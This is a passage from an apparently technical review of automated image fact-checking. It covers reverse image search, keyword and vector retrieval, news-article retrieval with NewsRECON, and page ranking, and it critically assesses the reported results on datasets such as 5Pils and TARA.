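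Cao and colleagues report that the browser increased the number of test-set pages with text by 24.4% for evidence about the claim's text and 15.7% for evidence about its images. For images, the average rose from 23.5 pages per claim to 27.2, or about 1,300 more pages over 352 claims. The reverse image search had left about 1,900 addresses without text, so the browser seems to have recovered roughly two thirds of them, which is a lot for such a simple change. Some of the recovered text may be of little use, because a page can load properly and still not mention the picture.

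The effect on the answers was smaller. Jung and colleagues ran their system on the development set with and without the extra text, using three models. The evidence score, which measures how much of the human annotators' evidence a system finds, rose by 0.03 to 0.04 with each model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it went from 0.481 to 0.511. The effect is probably real, since all three models improved and the gains are about twice the variation between repeated runs. Verdicts clearly improved only with the smallest model. The test added both kinds of page at once, so the image pages' contribution is unknown.

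Ullrich and Drchal, whose system came third in the shared task, changed the search engine instead. For each picture, their system takes these steps:

1. It sends the picture to Google Lens and receives up to 30 results, each with an address and a small copy of the matching image.
2. It scrapes each page.
3. It estimates when each page appeared and drops those newer than the claim.
4. It drops the pages that came back empty, which were mostly Facebook and Instagram posts.
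5. It passes the first nine remaining pages to the model.

A search costs $0.003, and a commercial scraping service charges $0.006 per page, so scraping the nine pages for one picture costs about five cents. A free scraper would remove most of the total cost. Trying two or three search engines on every picture is therefore affordable.

Cao and colleagues conclude that using several engines is "crucial" and cite Ullrich and Drchal's system as the example. The conclusion is plausible, but the example doesn't support it very well. Ullrich and Drchal discarded the organisers' image pages because these came without an address the system could cite, so Lens replaced the first engine instead of adding to it. They also say they did not test the system without the image search, so there is no figure for what Lens contributed. Since both engines belong to Google, they may well miss many of the same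 pictures.

The better reason to use several search engines is that human fact-checkers do, as Urbani advises. The articles behind 5Pils mention Google's image search most often (36.7%), but also Yandex (5.2%) and Bing (3.8%). Running the 5Pils images through all three would show how much the 66.2% rises.

### Searching with words

If no engine recognizes a picture, a person can still search for it with words. For the military convoy, a guess that the picture showed the war in Tigray led to the copy on Getty's site. The guess doesn't have to be reliable. If the convoy had been in Mali, the query would not have returned the picture, and the searcher would have tried another country.

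Tonglet and colleagues give a second example, a photograph of a fighter jet. The searcher recognizes an F/A-18 Hornet, looks up on Wikipedia who flies it, and searches for "F/A-18 Hornet fight aircraft united states". The picture is among the first results, on a page with all the context. The paper names the US Air Force as the main owner, but the Navy and the Marine Corps have flown the Hornet. The mistake did no harm because the query mentioned only the country. Both examples show that the method can work, but the team picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how often it does. The baseline does not use text searches.

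The main difficulty in automating this search is finding the right words for the query. *Fact-Checking with Contextual Narratives* (Dey, Awan and colleagues, 2025) presents CRAVE, a system that combines a reverse image search with a text search. A language model writes the first query from the text of the social media post. It then compares the results with the post on six points (who, what, when, where, why and how) and writes a new query about whatever the results did not cover. It does this for up to three rounds. The system then keeps only pages whose picture is very similar to the one in the post.

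The queries start from the claim, so for the Kabul photograph they would be about the Indian Air Force and Afghanistan, and refining them would be unlikely to lead to Tacloban. COVE has the same limitation. It searches for images using the caption it has to check, then keeps the captions of the results most similar to the picture. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors. If the caption is false, COVE will discard most of the results because they show the wrong event. The human searcher in the convoy example started from the picture. A vision-language model could do the same by describing the picture and guessing the event. The agent in *EviScene*, which can switch between image and text searches, comes closer to this.

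CRAVE also searches the archives of fact-checkers such as Snopes, PolitiFact and Full Fact. That makes sense for a practical tool, but CRAVE's results are not comparable with those of systems that follow the two rules.

The strongest evidence for searching with words comes from video. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) tested ways to find the original sources of misleading videos. Searching Google Lens for 16 frames from each video, and collecting up to 160 addresses, found the original 26% of the time. Repeated text searches, with no more than six candidates examined per video, found it up to 60% of the time. This is probably because Google indexes a video's cover image but few of the frames inside it, while titles and descriptions are easy to search. Google indexes photographs more fully, so the gap should be smaller for them, but the same reasoning applies to a photograph that Google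 has not indexed.

Geng and colleagues found less benefit from extra tools. On English claims, GPT-4o mini's verdicts were about as good with reverse image search results alone as they were when it ran as part of DEFAME, a system that also uses web search, image search and geolocation. They conclude that reverse image search is the most useful source of evidence. But the extra tools might matter more for the context questions, which need a source, a date, a place and a motive, whereas a verdict needs only one detail that contradicts the claim. Another option for pictures that the engines can't find is to search an archive of news articles.

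### Recovering the original of an altered picture

Altered pictures need an extra step because the alteration may have removed the details that identify the scene, as with the picture of Cristiano Ronaldo. The 5Pils baseline tries to find the unaltered version automatically. A detector first labels each picture as manipulated or not. If the label is "manipulated", the system assumes that the matching image with the oldest publication date is the original.

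The team trained the detector, a vision transformer (a common type of image model), on the 5Pils training set. Its F1 score was 51% on the validation set and 40% on the test set. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 40% would mean that six out of ten pictures the detector flagged were not manipulated, and that it missed six out of ten manipulated ones. The whole procedure produced a presumed original for 58 pictures.

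Tonglet and colleagues compared four versions of the system on manipulated pictures to see how much the detector's errors mattered. In each version, GPT-4 answered the questions from the image and the text. The first version skips the extra step. The second uses the real detector, and the third replaces the detector's output with the correct labels. The fourth, the oracle, gets the original picture that the fact-checkers had found, if it was still online.

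| Version | Source (ROUGE-L) | Date (exact match) | Date (Δ) | Location (ROUGE-L) | Location (COΔ) | Motivation (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 6.3 | 8.3 | 21.8 | 42.6 | 49.1 | 18.5 |
| Real detector | 6.0 | 8.3 | 23.0 | 44.7 | 49.1 | 19.0 |
| Perfect detector | 6.3 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 19.7 |
| Oracle | 9.3 | 10.0 | 22.7 | 45.8 | 47.6 | 20.4 |

The differences are tiny. Exact dates rose from 8.3% to 10.0%, which matches five and six correct answers out of 60, so a perfect detector probably gained a single date. Even the oracle helps less than one might expect. Tonglet and colleagues point to its gains for source and location, but for location only the wording of the answers improved, and the distance score fell. The gain for source, from 6.3% to 9.3%, is the most convincing, because the page with the original is the most likely to name whoever made it. With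 so few pictures, though, even this gain could come from two or three answers.

The perfect detector helps so little because it only identifies which pictures need an original, and the search results often don't contain one. The oldest match is then an earlier copy of the altered picture, or an image that matches only in part. Tonglet and colleagues suggest looking for the original by means other than reverse image search, or using an image editing model to remove the alteration.

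Better detectors would not change much by themselves, because the baseline would still have to find the original image. Geng and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors on M4FC, where the label covers wholly fake images as well as altered ones. The best reached an F1 of 70.3% and the worst 6.4%. All three improved a great deal after training on earlier cases from the dataset, so it is possible to build a better detector than the baseline's.

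In *RW-Post* (2025), a model receives the posted picture and one found by the search, and first judges whether they come from the same source. Only if they seem related does it compare them for signs of tampering. This should be easier than judging a picture alone. For example, a changed television screen behind Ronaldo is obvious next to the original. But the method depends on finding the original, and a difference between the two pictures doesn't show which one was altered.

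According to *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact-checks about images and other media, human fact-checkers' articles on manipulated pictures frequently include the unaltered version. Pictures made by AI have no earlier version, according to the same survey. For those, the oldest copy can at best lead to the person who made the picture, as it did with the digital artwork of the giant skeletons.

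## When reverse image search returns nothing

For 172 of the 624 pictures in 5Pils-OOC (28%), reverse image search returns no web pages. Tonglet and colleagues think this happens most with pictures that are new or have not circulated widely. A picture's subject also matters. *GeoSearch* (2026) presents a system that uses web images to work out where a photograph was taken. The system found no reliable match for some pictures, including scenes centred on people, natural scenery and everyday objects.

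Scores fall sharply without the retrieved pages. In the *COVE* paper, Tonglet and colleagues removed the web captions from their system's evidence. On news photographs, Δ for dates fell from 48.2% to 9.6%, and COΔ for places fell from 55.7% to 14.8%. In a version with no search results of any kind, looking up missing facts on Wikipedia added only 0.6 points for dates and 1.7 for places. Part of the drop probably reflects abstention, because the prompt tells the model to reply "unknown" when the evidence lacks the answer.

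People can often do better by looking for clues in the picture and then searching the news. *There's a Time and Place for Reasoning Beyond the Image* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which introduced TARA, gives the example of a street protest in India. A sign in Punjabi asks Prime Minister Modi why he sent "our vaccine" abroad. Face coverings place the scene in the pandemic, and short sleeves rule out winter. A search of news articles then leads to Punjab in May 2021.

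The same paper includes a small test of this. An expert looked at 30 pictures of famous news events from 2021 and could search for anything except the picture itself. The expert got 86% of the places and 76% of the dates exactly right. The test was easy because the expert chose from a list of all the correct answers in the test set, and the team had picked events that the expert would probably know. Still, the result suggests that news coverage often contains the date and place of a picture even when nobody can find the picture itself.

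### How NewsRECON finds related articles

NewsRECON, by Tonglet and colleagues, automates part of this search. It looks for articles about the same place and event as the picture, even if they don't contain the picture itself, and takes the answer from their place keywords and publication dates.

The team collected *New York Times* articles from 2010 to 2023 and removed every article that contained a development or test picture from TARA. To make up for the lost coverage, they searched the *Guardian*'s archive using each TARA picture's true date and the keywords of its original article. These *Guardian* articles cluster around the right answers, so including them would make the test easier. In the final tests, the search covers only *New York Times* articles, 65,754 for TARA and 77,538 for 5Pils-OOC. In an earlier version of the paper, the search also covered the *Guardian* articles, and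 scores for models using the articles were about a point higher.

Many articles describe nothing that a camera could record, so the team had a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, read each headline and drop articles without a visible event, such as one about President Obama's deficit targets. This cut the collection by more than three quarters, to 88,859 articles. The team checked 50 decisions by hand and agreed with 41, but 5 of the 25 rejected articles in that sample should have been kept. At that rate, the filter would have wrongly removed about 60,000 of the roughly 300,000 rejected articles, about two thirds as many as it kept. The sample is small, but the loss could matter more than the paper suggests.

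Headlines rarely describe a picture, so the same text model then wrote up to five captions for each article, describing photographs that could plausibly illustrate it. NewsRECON compares the picture with these captions.

The comparison starts with a bi-encoder, a model that turns the picture and each caption into separate vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. Because the caption vectors do not depend on the picture, the system can compute them once and store them. It then needs about 0.05 seconds to encode a new picture.

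The bi-encoder is CLIP, which the team fine-tuned on pictures from TARA. Nobody had marked which articles belong with which picture, so they used a rule. An article is relevant to a picture's location if one of its place keywords contains the true place. It is relevant to the event if it also appeared within seven days of the picture's publication. Training then used a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for rating the right caption above the other captions in the same batch:

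loss = −log( exp(s₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

Here s₁ is the similarity between the picture and its own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. Suppose a batch has three captions whose s/τ values are 2, 1 and 0. If the correct caption's value is 2, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If its value is 0, the fraction is 0.09 and the loss is 2.41. Training also applies the formula from each caption to all the pictures, and averages the two losses.

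Each batch held 256 pairs. The team made sure that no caption was relevant to two pictures in the same batch, because the loss would otherwise have penalized a correct match. Half of the pairs came from random articles, each with its own photograph, so that the model would also learn about events that the training pictures do not cover.

A cross-encoder then reorders the best results. It scores the query and one document together as a pair. This lets it learn which combinations of features matter, but it has to run again for every pair, so it is practical only for a short list. NewsRECON's cross-encoders are very light. They combine the finished CLIP vectors of the picture and a sentence and pass the result through one trained layer.

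For the location, the sentence is "An image from" followed by the article's place keywords. The system scores the top 20 articles this way, multiplies each score by the bi-encoder's score, and answers with the place of the highest-ranked article. This step takes 1.40 seconds on average.

Estimating the date takes one more step, because a single article is weak evidence. NewsRECON groups the top 50 articles into clusters of at least three that share a place keyword and appeared within 15 days of each other. A second cross-encoder compares the picture with a sentence that gives each cluster's place and its first and last dates. The answer is the publication date of the best article in the highest-scoring cluster. If there are fewer than two clusters, the system keeps the bi-encoder's order. Scoring the clusters takes only 0.16 seconds, because there are fewer clusters than articles.

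### Results with and without the articles

Tonglet and colleagues tested five open vision-language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the TARA test pictures, first without and then with NewsRECON's top three articles.

| Model | GREAT, picture only | GREAT, with articles | Exact date, picture only | Exact date, with articles | Exact place, picture only | Exact place, with articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
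| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 54.9 | 59.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 32.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.8 | 59.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 26.7 | 34.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 48.9 | 57.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 25.4 | 33.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 42.4 | 56.9 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 16.0 | 33.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 41.9 | 55.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 33.3 |

With the articles, every model improved by 4.5 to 14.5 points on GREAT, and the weakest improved most. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 13 points to under 4. NewsRECON scored 54.1% without any vision-language model, more than four of the five models scored from the picture alone. The articles therefore seem to account for most of the final score, and the model's reading of the picture adds 2 to 5 points.

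With the articles, the location part of GREAT rose by 7 to 22 points. The date part rose by only 2 to 7 points, to between 58% and 61%, which is still no better than a fixed guess. Δ is a better measure of date accuracy, and it rose for every model, to between 42% and 45%, so the articles do contain some information about dates. That information is too imprecise for a fact-checker who needs the day, since even the best model gave the exact date for fewer than one picture in twenty.

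TARA's test pictures are also easier than average in one respect, because Fu and colleagues showed each one to crowdworkers and dropped the date or place if most thought nobody could work it out from the image. Other pictures are harder for NewsRECON than for a person. TARA takes its dates from captions, so a photograph of the National Guard in Newark in 1967 that illustrated a 2017 article is dated 1967. NewsRECON can answer only with an article's publication date, and its oldest articles are from 2010.

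Other kinds of help did less than the articles. Using Amazon's face recognition service to name the celebrities in the picture raised the GREAT score of two models by up to 2 points and lowered it for the other three. The step-by-step prompts from *GETReason* lowered the score for all five, from 54.9% to 54.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 42.4% to 4.0% for InternVL3.5, although the method beat every alternative on TARA in *GETReason*'s own tests. The 4.0% score looks more like a failure to give usable answers than bad reasoning, so long chains of prompts may work poorly with small models.

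Larger models did not clearly help either. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored lower than the 7-billion version, and the 72-billion version was only slightly better. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the task does not benefit from scale, but two families of open models are too little evidence for that. In the *GETReason* tests, with one simple prompt for all models, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51.1% on the location part of GREAT, while the 7-billion Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.7%. Stronger models from 2026 might need the articles less, or use them better.

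### Which steps matter

The team measured each step on TARA's development set by how often a relevant article came first in the ranking.

| Version | Relevant to the location | Relevant to the event |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 18.6% | 1.7% |
| With the location cross-encoder | 28.6% | 1.5% |
| With the event cross-encoder | 20.2% | 2.1% |

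The location cross-encoder is the most useful part by far. For events, every version ranks a wrong article first about 98% of the time, and the versions differ by only a fraction of a point. Even the fine-tuned bi-encoder's top 100 results included an article relevant to the event for only 43.7% of pictures.

Writing captions for every article made little difference. With the newspapers' own abstracts in place of the captions, the figure for the top 100 was 42.6%. Matching the picture against the photograph that illustrates each article did much worse, at 29.5%. Tonglet and colleagues suggest that two photographs can share a misleading detail, such as the same flag, which indicates the country but not the event.

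The NewsRECON paper includes a manual check of the top three articles for 30 test pictures in each task. At least one article matched the picture's location in 20 cases, and at least one matched the event in 7. The paper reports these results as 66.7% and 23.3% of the 90 retrieved articles, but its counts show that they are shares of the pictures. The shares of articles are 57% and 19%. So NewsRECON often gets the location right from an article about a different event there.

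This also affects how far a user can trust its scores. Location answers with higher scores were generally more likely to be exact. Date answers were most accurate at scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and less accurate above that range. A newsroom could use the location score to decide which answers to check first, but should ignore the date score.

The size of the collection had a small effect. NewsRECON scored 54.4% on GREAT with a random third of the articles and 55.6% with all 77,000. Tonglet and colleagues expect small, steady gains from adding more, which seems right for articles of the same kind. But a random third has the same mix of countries as the whole collection, so the experiment doesn't test what newspapers from other parts of the world would add.

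### The test on pictures from fact-checks

5Pils-OOC is a harder test because most of its pictures come from East Africa and South Asia, and 150 of them are from 2022 and 2023, after TARA ends. The team added articles from those years without retraining NewsRECON. Keeping up with the news this way is an advantage over relying on what a model learned in training.

COVE had the best score across the full set of 624 pictures because it could read the pages that reverse image search had found. On the 172 pictures for which the search found no pages, Qwen2.5-VL with NewsRECON's articles scored more than 8 points higher than COVE on GREAT.

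The articles account for only part of that lead. COVE uses older models and may reply "unknown", which scores zero. The prompt for Qwen2.5-VL asks only for a date or a place, so the model guesses every time. In the earlier version of the paper, the lead over COVE was more than 10 points, while adding the articles raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on 5Pils-OOC by 3.8 points. The newer model's guessing may account for more of the lead than the articles do.

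A program can combine the two systems by checking whether the search returned any pages, then using COVE for the 452 pictures that have them and NewsRECON for the rest.

### What limits the method

The first limitation Tonglet and colleagues list is the narrow range of newspapers. Both are in English, one from the United States and one from Britain, and the final tests use only one of them. Many of the events behind the pictures in 5Pils-OOC, such as a local protest in South Sudan, may never have appeared in the *New York Times*. Adding newspapers from India, Ethiopia or Kenya would address this, but NewsRECON would then need a multilingual retriever.

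The training labels are a deeper problem. The rule for events checks only the place and the week, so an article about a fire in New York counts as a match for a photograph of a protest there three days earlier. When the team checked 30 articles matched by this rule, only 11 described the same event as the picture. Nearly all training pairs have the right place but most have the wrong event, which probably helps explain why NewsRECON learned to find places much better than events. Labels from people who had read the articles would be more accurate, but expensive to collect.

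People choose an old picture for a false story because it looks like the event in the story, a difficulty that TARA does not test. The photograph of the crowded aircraft, for example, could pass for a scene from Kabul. A system that ranks articles by how well their captions fit the picture could easily put the Kabul evacuation first, and so support the false claim with a newspaper article. The top three articles can also mislead a vision-language model that answered correctly from the picture alone.

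NewsRECON also answers only the questions about date and location. An article about the right event might suggest why someone took the picture, but it cannot name the photographer unless it contains the picture. To identify the source, a fact-checker still has to find a copy of the picture or ask the person who posted it.

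## Ranking the pages and deciding how much to pass on

The pages that reverse image search finds vary in usefulness. For the Kabul photograph, some pages might describe the evacuation of Tacloban, some might repeat the false claim, and others might use the picture only as decoration. Long prompts also cost money, and a model can overlook the one useful sentence in them. So a system needs to rank the pages and set a cutoff.

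### Ranking by similarity to the picture

For the 5Pils baseline, Tonglet and colleagues rank the pages with a multilingual version of CLIP, because more than a third of the pages are not in English. CLIP turns the picture into a vector v and the text of each page into a vector t. The page's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the picture's vector is (1, 0), a page with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and a page with (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6.

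The baseline passes the three highest-scoring pages to the model, about half of what the search finds for an average picture. When the search finds three pages or fewer, the model gets all of them, and the ranking changes only their order.

The score does not depend on the question, so the model reads the same three pages whether it has to say who took the picture, when, where or why. This is a weakness because the best page for identifying the source might be a gallery with little more than a photo credit. A credit resembles nothing in the picture, so the page should score poorly. Similarity also doesn't separate true stories from false ones, as with NewsRECON's articles.

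### Measuring the order

Tonglet and colleagues evaluate the ranking with nDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. Each page has a relevance value, and a page counts for less the further down the list it appears:

DCG = Σ relevance of page i / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Suppose three pages have relevance 3, 2 and 0, and a system returns them in the order 2, 0, 3. The DCG is 2/1 + 0/1.58 + 3/2 = 3.5. The best order gives 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26, so the nDCG is 3.5 / 4.26 = 0.82. This score is high for a list with the best page last, but it is slightly below 0.83, the average over all six possible orders. The worst order, 0, 2, 3, scores 0.65.

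An nDCG therefore means little without a comparison. The team compared CLIP with a simple alternative, which sorts the pages by publication date.

| Question | By date | By CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40.15 | 43.55 | 3.40 |
| Date | 61.90 | 62.17 | 0.27 |
| Location | 55.75 | 61.40 | 5.65 |
| Motivation | 64.18 | 71.92 | 7.74 |

CLIP is ahead on all four questions, but for the date it has practically no advantage over a method that needs no model. That makes sense, since a page's resemblance to a picture is little help in telling when someone took it. The paper gives no score for a random order, so it isn't clear how much either method improves on chance.

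The scores for the source may be low for a different reason. Many pictures probably have no page that shares any words with the reference answer, and standard software scores such pictures zero. If every picture had one useful page in seven, a random order would score 0.52 on average, more than either method gets.

The relevance values have problems of their own. Nobody marked which pages were useful. Instead, the target ranking sorts the pages by n-gram overlap, the number of words and short phrases that a page shares with the reference answer. This works well for an unusual place name, because a page that contains "Tacloban" is very likely to help with the location. It works less well for the other answers to the Kabul questions:

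- The reference for the source is "US Airforce's official website". The credit "U.S. Air Force photo" contains the right answer but may share no words with it, while any page that mentions an "official website" shares two.
- The reference for the date is "2013", which also matches a copyright notice at the foot of a page.
- The reference for the motivation includes "to", "the" and "in", which occur on nearly every English page. If every page has some relevance, even a bad order scores well, which may be why motivation has the highest nDCG.

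A page in Hindi or Amharic shares hardly any words with an English reference, however useful the page is. So the comparison shows that CLIP tends to rank pages on the right subject first. It doesn't show whether this ranking leads to better answers, which the team could have tested by generating answers from the pages in date order.

Combining the two orders could also help, because older pages are less likely to repeat a recent false claim, while CLIP can lower the rank of pages that barely concern the picture. A combined score would be very easy to try.

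### Three pages or ten

Tonglet and colleagues limited the number of pages, k, to three because of the cost of GPT-4. They tested other values of k with LLaVA, which runs on their own hardware, giving it each validation image and between one and ten pages.

| Pages passed on | Source (ROUGE-L) | Date (exact match) | Date (Δ) | Location (COΔ) | Motivation (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 42.7 | 39.9 | 3.2 |
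| 3 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 42.9 | 40.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 3.7 |

No single number of pages (k) is best for every question. Source does best with one page, location with five and motivation with ten. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that a separate k for each question would improve the results, but the evidence for this is rather thin. The validation set has about 168 pictures, so the rise in exact dates from 2.1% to 4.6% comes from three or four of them, and the scores for source and date go up and down with no clear pattern. Repeated runs gave similar numbers, but they used the same pictures, so they show only that the model is consistent.

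More pages probably didn't help for several reasons. The search found fewer than seven pages per picture on average, so for many pictures a limit of ten gives the model the same pages as a limit of five. The extra pages are also the ones CLIP ranked lowest. The version of LLaVA tested can take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the picture, which is too few for ten full news articles.

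Newer models have removed most of the limits on cost and prompt length. Ullrich and Drchal's system gives GPT-5.1 about 11,000 tokens per claim, and the whole call costs $0.013 on average. Long prompts had already worked well for claims without images. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes an earlier system that used a simple search and a 14-billion-parameter model with a long prompt. It came first in a contest for open models on a single graphics card. This is encouraging, but the result doesn't show how much the prompt's length contributed.

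A direct test of the number of items points the other way, though it concerns images. *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in the AVerImaTeC shared task. The system searches for images in two ways and keeps the top three from each search. When the team kept only the top image from each search, in a version with an open model, the evidence score rose from 0.267 to 0.288 and the time per claim fell from 475 to 199 seconds. The gain is small enough to be chance, but the extra images weren't needed.

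Another option is to condense the text before answering. The winning system, by Jung and colleagues, takes the ten best passages from the text search and ten more from the pages found by reverse image search. Each passage is about 6,000 characters long because the system adds the text just before and after the part that matched, so the total could reach some 120,000 characters, far more than the 5Pils baseline passes on. Three separate model calls then turn this evidence into reports, which replace the raw pages. Without the reports, the evidence score fell with all three models tested, for example from 0.489 to 0.422 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. So a model can apparently use a lot of text if it condenses it first. But the team did not vary the number of passages, so ten from each search may be too many or too few.

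### Ranking by the question

COVE, by Tonglet and colleagues, orders its evidence differently for each question. It counts the named entities in each web caption (names of people, places, organisations and the like) and puts the captions with the most entities of the right type first. It counts dates for the date question, countries, cities, buildings and other places for the location question, and organisations for the source question.

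If the captions are "People board a plane in Tacloban, Philippines" and "Indian Air Force evacuates 800 from Kabul", the Tacloban caption comes first for the location question because it names two places. The Kabul caption is false, but it comes first for the source question because it names an organisation. The count measures whether a caption contains the right kind of answer, not whether the answer is true. A credit that gives only a photographer's name would not raise the source count, although the photographer is often the source. The program that finds the names is built for English, so it probably misses many names in Amharic or Hindi titles.

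COVE passes on up to ten captions. The search finds fewer than that for most pictures, so the ranking usually affects only their order. The paper includes no test of COVE without the ranking, and it lists better caption ranking as future work.

A more thorough approach is in Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Multimodal Retrieval for Automated Verification of Image–Text Claims*, which describes the system that came fourth in the shared task. For questions about the image, it ranks the pages from reverse image search as follows:

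1. It cuts each page into pieces of at most 60 tokens.
2. It turns each piece into a vector with SigLIP, a model of the same kind as CLIP.
3. It averages the picture's vector with the vector of a text made up of the claim and the question.
4. It compares this average with every piece, and scores each page by the mean of its three best pieces.
5. It passes on the three best pieces from each of the top five pages.

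The model then reads at most about 900 tokens from these pages for each question. Splitting the pages into short pieces should help with long articles, where a single sentence about the picture would hardly affect a vector for the whole text. A page can rank high if just three pieces match. The order also depends on the question, as it should, but the query includes the claim too, which pulls pages that repeat a false claim towards the top. A system for context questions could leave the claim out.

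An earlier version of the system, which used only a keyword search, had an evidence score of 0.119 on the development set, against 0.223 for the final version. Tsoneva and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better retrieval, which is plausible, but they also changed how the system writes its questions, so the effect of the ranking alone is unknown.

Upravitelev and colleagues provide some evidence on what a query should contain. Both of their image searches use ColPali, a model that gives each small patch of an image its own vector, matches every word of a query to the most similar patch, and adds up the similarities. One search uses only the picture from the claim, while the other adds the claim's text and a generated question. Removing the picture-only search barely changed the evidence score, which was 0.267 with it and 0.270 without it. Removing the search that includes text cut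 the score to 0.090, a larger drop than removing all text pages caused (0.137).

Words in the query therefore matter a great deal, but the generated question contributed little. Leaving it out lowered the evidence score only to 0.249. The system writes one general question per claim, so this result is little evidence about specific questions such as "When was the image taken?". It is reasonable to expect that ranking by the question improves answers about date or source, but nobody has tested this properly.

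### Keyword search, vectors and invented evidence

Ranking matters much more when a system also searches with words. In the AVerImaTeC test set, the collection for an average claim has about 1,430 pages of text from keyword searches and only 23.5 from reverse image search. A system can't read all the keyword results, so most teams narrow them in two stages.

The first stage is often BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. It adds up a score for each word that a query and a passage share. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages score somewhat lower. BM25 is fast and handles names well, but a query about an "evacuation" will not match a page that only says "airlift". The second stage, dense retrieval, compares vectors of the query and the passages, so it can match different words with similar meanings. Upravitelev and colleagues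 take 1,000 candidates from BM25 and keep the five closest by vector. Their choice of vector model made little difference, and one with 0.6 billion parameters did at least as well as one with 4 billion.

Similar passages can crowd out the rest, as several copies of one news story might. Ullrich and Drchal use vectors to find 20 passages and then pick seven with a method called maximal marginal relevance, which subtracts credit for repetition:

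score = 0.8 × similarity to the claim − 0.2 × highest similarity to a passage already chosen

A near-copy with similarities of 0.80 and 0.95 scores 0.45, while a fresh passage with 0.75 and 0.30 scores 0.54 and is chosen first. This ranking would suit reverse image search results, where many pages repeat the same story, but the system applies it only to the text search. Pages from Google Lens stay in the order the engine returned them. Ullrich and Drchal say they did not tune the limit of nine, which was convenient because it kept the source labels short.

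*REVEAL*, by Tariq and Kementchedjhieva (2026), addresses the difference in wording between questions and the pages that answer them. A question such as "Is this image authentic?" shares few words with a page that calls the picture a deepfake. The system therefore uses a language model to write the kind of evidence such a page might contain, such as a short fact-checking note about the claim, and searches with that text. The text can be inaccurate as long as it resembles the right page.

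The system also searches with the question, with the claim, and with the claim plus words such as "hoax" and "fact check". It merges the four lists by giving each page a score:

score = Σ weight of the query / (60 + rank of the page in that query's list)

The "hoax" query has a weight of 3, the question 2, the claim 1.5 and the invented text 1. A page that comes 30th for the "hoax" query scores 3/90 = 0.0333. This is slightly more than the 2/61 = 0.0328 scored by a page that comes first for the question and appears in no other list. The system then reorders the top 500 pages by vector similarity, multiplies the score of pages from known fact-checkers and some news agencies by 1.5, and keeps 15.

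Tariq and Kementchedjhieva added the parts one at a time and measured the results on the 152 development claims.

| Version | Evidence score | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 and CLIP | 0.244 | 0.211 |
| SigLIP2 instead of CLIP | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| With invented evidence | 0.279 | 0.250 |
| With weighted merging | 0.260 | 0.257 |
| With reordering by vectors | 0.292 | 0.303 |

The invented evidence and the reordering helped most, but the reordering slowed each text search to 35 to 45 seconds. The weighted merging lowered the evidence score and raised the verdict score by 0.007, a difference of one claim. That is too small to show that merging filtered out distracting pages, as Tariq and Kementchedjhieva suggest.

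The "hoax" query and the bonus for fact-checkers are fine for a newsroom tool, but on a test like 5Pils they would mainly help a system find fact-checks that the filter had missed. They also favour evidence that a claim is false. One true claim says a rock in Finland has balanced on another for 11,000 years. The system found a page that gave 11,500 years and rejected the claim, possibly because the "hoax" query had also brought in pages about hoaxes.

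Changing the image model had little effect in REVEAL, and in COVE's tests, verdicts were equally accurate with SigLIP and the large version of CLIP. Upravitelev and colleagues got a higher evidence score with a newer model than with ColPali (0.287 against 0.267), but the newer model took two more minutes per claim. Cao and colleagues conclude that the choice of multimodal retriever plays "a crucial role", which seems too strong for such mixed results.

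A language model assigns all the evidence scores. Cao and colleagues had people rate how fully some of the same evidence covered the annotators' evidence. The correlation between the automatic scores and these ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between versions of a system is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but a drop from 0.267 to 0.090 is probably real.

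For context questions, most of these ranking and selection steps are unnecessary if a system uses only reverse image search, because a model from 2026 can read all seven pages found for an average picture. They become useful once the system also runs keyword searches, as a human fact-checker would.

### Which parts of a page to pass on

A page's title, text, site name, author and publication date help answer different questions. The site name can point to the source, as with a picture on the US Air Force's website. The author field is riskier because it normally gives the name of the article's writer, which a model could wrongly report as the photographer's.

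The publication date is probably the most useful field after the caption. A picture can't be newer than the oldest page that shows it, so a 2013 page with the Kabul photograph rules out 2021, even if the model can't read the page's language. The picture may be older than the page, though, because a news site may use an archive picture years after it was taken. A prompt should therefore give the model the earliest date and explain that the picture may be older.

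On 5Pils-OOC, every system received only the page titles, and Tonglet and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well a system can predict the context. The 5Pils baseline, rebuilt with a newer vision-language model, scored a Δ of 1.8% for dates and a COΔ of 21.8% for places. In the 2024 study, LLaVA had the fuller text of the pages and scored 39.4% for dates and 40.3% for places. The drop is much larger for dates, as one would expect, since headlines often name a place but rarely a year.

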